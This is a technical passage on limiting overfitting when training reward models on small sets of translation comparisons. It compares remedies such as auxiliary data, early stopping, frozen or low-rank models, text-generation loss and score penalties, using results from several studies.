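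No published study seems to have run this test on reward models. Wen and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt while keeping the amount of annotation fixed, but only in test data. The case for the test therefore depends on the argument that a reward model learns overlapping information from pairs that share a source sentence.

Even with cross-validation over all 200 sentences, the test can also reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, whereas Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1 point from doubling their data. Gains may be larger when a project starts with very little data, but a flat curve could still mean that the effect is too small to detect.

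## Ways to reduce overfitting when comparisons are few

In the published experiment closest to the translation project, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler trained reward models on human judgements of 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks (*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Each sentence had one translation from a general system and one from a system adapted to TED talks. The researchers used an automatic metric to score quality, and picked the 400 pairs that differed most in quality and least in length.

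Sixteen students rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 compared them in pairs. Agreement was low with both methods. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons. Correcting for harsh and lenient raters raised the alpha for the ratings to 0.28.

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model to predict the average ratings and fitted another, a Bradley-Terry model, to the comparisons. They tested both on 1,314 other translations by correlating the models' scores with the translation edit rate, which measures how many edits would turn a translation into a reference translation. Fewer edits are better, so a good reward model has a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.22 for the ratings model and −0.13 for the pairwise model, and the researchers suspected overfitting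 to the small training set.

Overlapping pairs can't have caused the overfitting, because each source group contained only one pair. Disagreement between annotators doesn't explain the weak pairwise result, because the correlation was still −0.13 when the labels came from BLEU scores instead of people. But the test pools translations of different sentences, which favours the ratings model because a model can score better by predicting which sentences are hard to translate.

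The paper calls the 1,314 translations "held-out", but it doesn't say whether any of their source sentences, or the talks those sentences came from, also appeared in the training data. If any did, the correlations on new sentences could be even weaker.

To limit overfitting, the researchers added auxiliary data. They used a system to translate 10,000 sentences from outside the TED talks, kept nine candidate translations of each, and labelled all 90,000 with BLEU. Each training batch came from this data with probability 0.8 and from the human judgements otherwise. The auxiliary data should limit reliance on cues that happen to fit one TED sentence, because such cues will often raise the loss on some of the 10,000 others. It should also limit response recall, because less of the training uses the 800 judged translations. The researchers found that a probability of 0.8 worked best, but they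 give no correlation for a model trained without the auxiliary data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Even these weak reward models were useful. The general translation system scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. Reinforcement learning raised this to 28.1 with the ratings model and 27.8 with the pairwise model, compared with 27.5 when the system learned directly from the 800 ratings. The researchers also kept the system close to its most probable translations, since the reward model would have been less reliable on less probable ones.

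The 2018 reward models started with little more than fixed vectors for pieces of words. A developer in 2026 would start from a large pretrained language model and could use years of human ratings from WMT as auxiliary data. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with 800 translations now.

### More sentences or more translations per sentence

Suppose the project can pay for 1,200 comparisons. It could divide them in several ways:

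| Source sentences | Translations of each | Comparisons | Translations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 400 | 3 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1,200 | 2 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

In the worst case, each source sentence counts as one independent example, so the last option provides six times as many independent examples as the first. It also exposes the model to more verbs and idioms, and provides more sentences that can contradict a false cue.

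However, comparisons don't all take the same amount of time, because annotators have to read each new sentence. Suppose reading a source sentence takes 20 seconds, reading a translation takes 10 and making a comparison takes 5. A sentence with four translations and all six comparisons then takes 90 seconds, while one with two translations and one comparison takes 45. In five hours, annotators could make either 1,200 comparisons from 200 sentences or 400 comparisons from 400 sentences, so the realistic choice is much less one-sided.

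*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) covers a related task, training process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a maths problem. It concludes that the variety of problems matters more than the number of labels. Models trained on 100,000 solutions to 100,000 different problems consistently beat models trained on PRM800K, which has 800,000 labelled steps from 75,000 solutions to only 12,000 problems. But the two datasets come from different projects, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

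*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) controls the comparison better by training search models on a fixed number of labels, each marking a passage as relevant to a query. The labels covered either every query once, half the queries twice, a third three times or a quarter four times. The more labels each query had, the worse the models were at putting a relevant passage near the top of the results. The paper recommends covering more queries when labels are expensive, and increasing both the number of queries and the number of labels per query when a language model can supply labels cheaply.

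However, the prompt decoder that Lu and colleagues built worked better when trained on several responses per prompt than on the same number of responses spread over more prompts. A reward model also has to learn what distinguishes translations of the same sentence, but a single pair of translations already shows one such difference.

Collecting more translations per sentence is also better when a client has only 200 sentences or when the reward model will score new translations of the same sentences.

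Wen and colleagues found an advantage to having more responses per prompt in test sets, which doesn't show how to divide a training budget. The advantage applied only to best-of-n sampling, and on a small budget it faded quickly as they added responses. They found no significant advantage with reinforcement learning.

A project can also choose its comparisons in rounds, using the current reward model to find informative pairs. The selection methods in *Reviving The Classics* (2025) did better when annotators labelled small batches between rounds. With grouped data, such a method might repeatedly choose pairs from the same difficult sentence, so limiting the number of pairs from each source sentence makes sense.

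### Stopping early and weighting by sentence

Early stopping should limit how much the reward model memorizes responses and relies on sentence-specific cues, because networks tend to learn widely shared patterns first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets a firm rule of training for one epoch, and adds that validation accuracy above 75% often means the model has overfitted to quirks in the annotation. By contrast, *You Only Judge Once* (2026) trained its reward model for three epochs on 436,000 preference samples.

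The guide's rule is for datasets of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs, and one epoch on a small dataset gives far fewer weight updates. With 64 sentences per batch, as in InstructGPT's training, one pass over 200 sentences gives only four updates, so the model would hardly change. With eight sentences per batch, it gives 25, which may still be too few.

A grouped validation curve, averaged over all the cross-validation folds, is therefore more useful than a fixed rule for choosing the number of updates for the final model. The chat reward models in the 2026 memorisation study did best after one epoch, but they had far more data.

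Weighting the loss by source sentence helps when some sentences have more comparisons than others, since an unweighted loss rewards memorising the larger groups more. InstructGPT's developers divided each pair's loss by the number of pairs in its group, so every prompt had equal influence.

Equal influence may go too far, because ten translations do contain more information than four. A compromise is to multiply each pair's loss by 2/K, where K is the number of translations of that sentence. The group's total weight is then

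K(K − 1)/2 × 2/K = K − 1

which is its number of independent score differences, 9 for a sentence with ten translations and 3 for one with four. Neither method changes anything in the translation project, whose groups are all the same size.

### Updating fewer parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. For a d × d weight matrix, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, one d × r and the other r × d, so the developer trains 2dr numbers instead of d². *You Only Judge Once* used r = 64 on a language model with d = 2,560, so each square matrix of that size had 327,680 trainable numbers instead of about 6.6 million.

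Training only added weights should make it harder for a reward model to build new features for individual sentences, but the model can still memorise them. The translation project has only 600 independent score differences to fit, far fewer than the number of trainable values in the added weights for a single matrix. The chat reward models in the memorisation study also used added weights and still memorised some pairs.

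A developer can go further and freeze the whole language model, training only the layer that produces the score. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the researchers compared this with several other remedies, using a language model of 2 billion parameters. They trained on 400,000 or 40,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of chat comparisons, and tested on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two other datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

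| Method | Same collection, 400K / 40K | HHH-Alignment, 400K / 40K | MT-Bench, 400K / 40K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
| Frozen language model | 63.8 / 63.9 | 66.4 / 68.6 | 69.5 / 68.2 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 / 68.5 | 72.1 / 68.8 | 71.2 / 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three models | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 |
| Added text-generation loss | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 |

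The frozen model was the least accurate in every column. But on the same collection, its accuracy did not fall when the training data was cut to a tenth, while the standard model's fell by 3.3 points. The gap between them narrowed from 8.3 points to 4.9. If it kept narrowing at that rate, the two would be equally accurate at around 1,500 pairs, close to the size of the translation project. Two data points are weak support for this extrapolation, but they are a reason to include a frozen model among the candidates.

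Label smoothing, which penalises overconfident predictions, didn't consistently help. Ensembles did, though they require several training runs.

Going from 40,000 to 400,000 pairs is 3.3 doublings, so the standard model gained about 1 point per doubling. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found a similar gain for summaries, 1.1 points per doubling.

Other methods leave all the weights unchanged. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) gives a frozen model up to 130 labelled examples and records the average activity of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. A search procedure picks the most useful heads. When the model judges a new response, the method inserts the averages into those heads and uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" to a question about quality as the score.

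With one 7-billion-parameter model, this method scored 77.2% on RewardBench, compared with 72.0% for the same model with no examples and 74.6% with eight examples in its prompt. On the benchmark's harder chat questions it scored 57.1%, slightly below the 58.6% the model got with no examples. Averaging over many examples preserves little detail about any one response, so the method should limit memorisation of individual sentences.

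### Keeping the text-generation loss

The last row of the table is the method that Yang and colleagues proposed, called the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). A new scoring layer starts with random weights, and the updates it sends through the rest of the network can damage what the language model learned in pretraining. GRM therefore keeps the original layer for predicting text and trains both layers together:

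L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss. In the simplest version, L_text is low when the model gives a high probability to the text of the preferred response, and α sets the balance between the two losses. The reward layer and the text-prediction layer share the same internal representation, so training can't easily change it to separate a few pairs if the change makes text generation worse. This should limit how much the model memorizes responses or relies on cues specific to one source sentence.

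With 40,000 pairs, GRM raised accuracy on the same collection by 2.7 points, about as much as the standard model would gain from six or seven times as many pairs. With 400,000, GRM raised it by only 1.1 points. The larger gain with less data is encouraging for small projects, but 40,000 pairs is still 33 times as many as the translation project has.

This text loss may cause problems with grouped data, because a translation can be preferred in one pair and rejected in another. For the train sentence, "The train is cancelled today" is preferred three times, "The train has been cancelled for today" twice and "The train is late today" once. The loss would therefore train the model to write the mistranslation "late". It would also repeat the best translation three times per epoch, which could strengthen the model's memory of that text. Applying the loss only to the top-ranked translation, once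 per group, would avoid both problems.

### Constraining the scores

Another group of remedies adds a penalty on the scores themselves. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, proposed penalising the average score in each batch:

L = L_BT + λ · (average score in the batch)²

L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss, and λ was 0.001 in the main experiments. The researchers found that ordinary training makes the model's internal representations vary more and more in size, and they attribute poor performance on new data to this variation. The penalty made the variation much smaller.

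The reason the penalty works is less clear. The derivative of a squared average depends only on the average, so the penalty pushes every score in the batch equally, not in proportion to its size as Hong and colleagues say. If a model has memorised a pair and scores its translations +5 and −5, those scores add nothing to the average and incur no penalty. Tan and Monz's limit on scores above 3 or below −3 would restrain that model directly.

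The study's test design is more relevant to grouped data than most. Each training prompt had four responses, two of which formed the training pair. The researchers tested on the other two, then on new prompts, on responses from four new models, and on new prompts and new models together. Another reward model supplied all the labels. They report accuracy for the first test and Kendall's tau for the others. If there are no ties, a tau of τ means that (1 + τ)/2 of pairs are in the right order, which puts all four results on the same scale:

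| Language model | Loss | Training prompts | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Bradley-Terry | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | With penalty | 85.4% | 86.0% | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | Bradley-Terry | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | With penalty | 84.9% | 85.1% | 82.0% | 81.5% |

The penalty improved accuracy on new prompts by about 1 point, but even without it, the models were almost as accurate on new prompts as on the prompts they had trained on. With one pair from each of 51,200 prompts, they had apparently memorised little about individual prompts that could help them judge other responses to those prompts. The experiment therefore can't show whether the penalty would reduce that kind of memorisation in a project with 200 sentences. Responses from new models were a much bigger problem, lowering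 accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

On RM-Bench, a test built around subtle differences between responses, a stronger penalty raised accuracy on the hard questions from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easy ones from 88.4% to 81.9%. The overall score stayed at about 70%.

Results are less favourable for a related penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested this penalty at several strengths, and its developers decided to train without it.

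*reWordBench* (2025) trains a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. This made the model's accuracy more robust to altered test inputs, including alterations that had little to do with paraphrasing. The training should also discourage a model from recalling the exact wording of a response. But a model could still memorise that translations meaning "the train is cancelled" are preferred for one German sentence, and give every paraphrase of them a high score.

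### Starting from a general reward model

A developer can also start from a reward model already trained on many other sentences. This is like using the auxiliary data in the 2018 study, except that the model trains on the other data first. The general model should already prefer accurate translations, so it only needs to learn the client's particular preferences, such as terminology, from the project's comparisons. Smaller changes to the model leave less opportunity for memorisation, provided training stops early.

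The first step is to test the general model without further training. If it has never trained on the project's sentences, all 1,200 pairs can serve as test data. With 200 sentences and an intra-group correlation of 0.3, the standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with 4.7 for 40 sentences. The developer can then tune the model using grouped cross-validation. If tuning doesn't improve accuracy on new sentences, the untuned model is the safer choice.

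Tuning is most likely to help when the general model makes many mistakes on the client's texts. Otherwise it may mostly teach the model the annotators' errors. In the 2025 experiment with 130 examples, most of the accuracy came from the general starting point. The frozen model scored 72.0% before it received any examples, and the examples added 5.2 points.

### Which remedies were tested on new sentences

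Most of the evidence comes from datasets far larger than the translation project:

| Remedy | Should mainly limit | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary data | Response recall and sentence-specific cues | 800 translations | Held-out translations, perhaps of familiar sentences |
| One epoch | Response recall and sentence-specific cues | 57,900 pairs or more | New users, mostly with new prompts |
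| Grouped batches with equal weights | Repetition and oversized groups | About 33,000 prompts | Prompts from new users |
| Frozen language model | Response recall and sentence-specific cues | 40,000 pairs or more | Held-out pairs and two other datasets |
| Text-generation loss | Response recall and sentence-specific cues | 40,000 pairs or more | Held-out pairs and two other datasets |
| Penalty on the batch average | Unclear | 51,200 pairs | New prompts, new response models, and both |
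| Inserted activations | Response recall and sentence-specific cues | Up to 130 examples | Ordinary benchmarks |

An ordinary benchmark usually contains new prompts, but its task, responses and source of labels also differ from those in the training data. A higher score on it therefore doesn't show that a remedy reduced memorisation of particular prompts. Of the experiments in the table, only the one by Hong and colleagues tested new prompts and new response models separately.

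*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained a scoring layer on a frozen language model and tested it on 1,000 prompts that were absent from the pool of training pairs. But the study compared ways of choosing which pairs to label, so it can't show whether freezing the model helped.

None of these experiments measured whether a remedy narrows the split gap when a reward model has 1,200 pairs from 200 sentences. A developer could test this by training the model with and without the remedy and comparing both the gap and the accuracy on new sentences. Accuracy on new sentences matters because a remedy that narrows the gap just by lowering accuracy on familiar sentences has reduced memorisation without improving the reward model.

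### A shortcut in every group

None of these remedies reliably stops a reward model from learning to prefer short translations if the shorter translation wins 65% of comparisons in every part of the data. Early stopping could even encourage this preference, because networks learn such widespread patterns first. Weighting by sentence doesn't help when the pattern is equally common in every group, and adding new sentences only reinforces it. A general reward model may already have the same bias.

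Removing a shortcut, such as judging translations by their length, requires changing the data or using a loss that targets the shortcut. Kreutzer and colleagues chose pairs of similar length, so length did little to predict the winner. But each pair still contained one translation from the general system and one from the adapted system. If the adapted system usually won, a reward model could have learned to predict the winner by recognising that system's style.

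A project can rebalance comparisons it has already collected by weighting them. If the shorter translation won 780 of the 1,200 pairs and the longer one won 420, giving each of the 780 pairs a weight of 420/780, or about 0.54, would make the total weight of the two groups equal. A model could then no longer lower its average loss just by preferring shorter translations.

Changing the loss has had mixed results. In *BaseReward*, dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length brought no improvement. The extra term that Lu and colleagues add to the loss is almost unrelated to length, and in their tests it made reward models less likely to favour a padded answer.

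Rebalancing also has a drawback when length is partly a sign of quality. If the longer translations often lose because they add information that isn't in the German, reducing the weight of those pairs weakens the model's training against additions. The developer would need to check some of the pairs by hand to find out why the shorter translation won.
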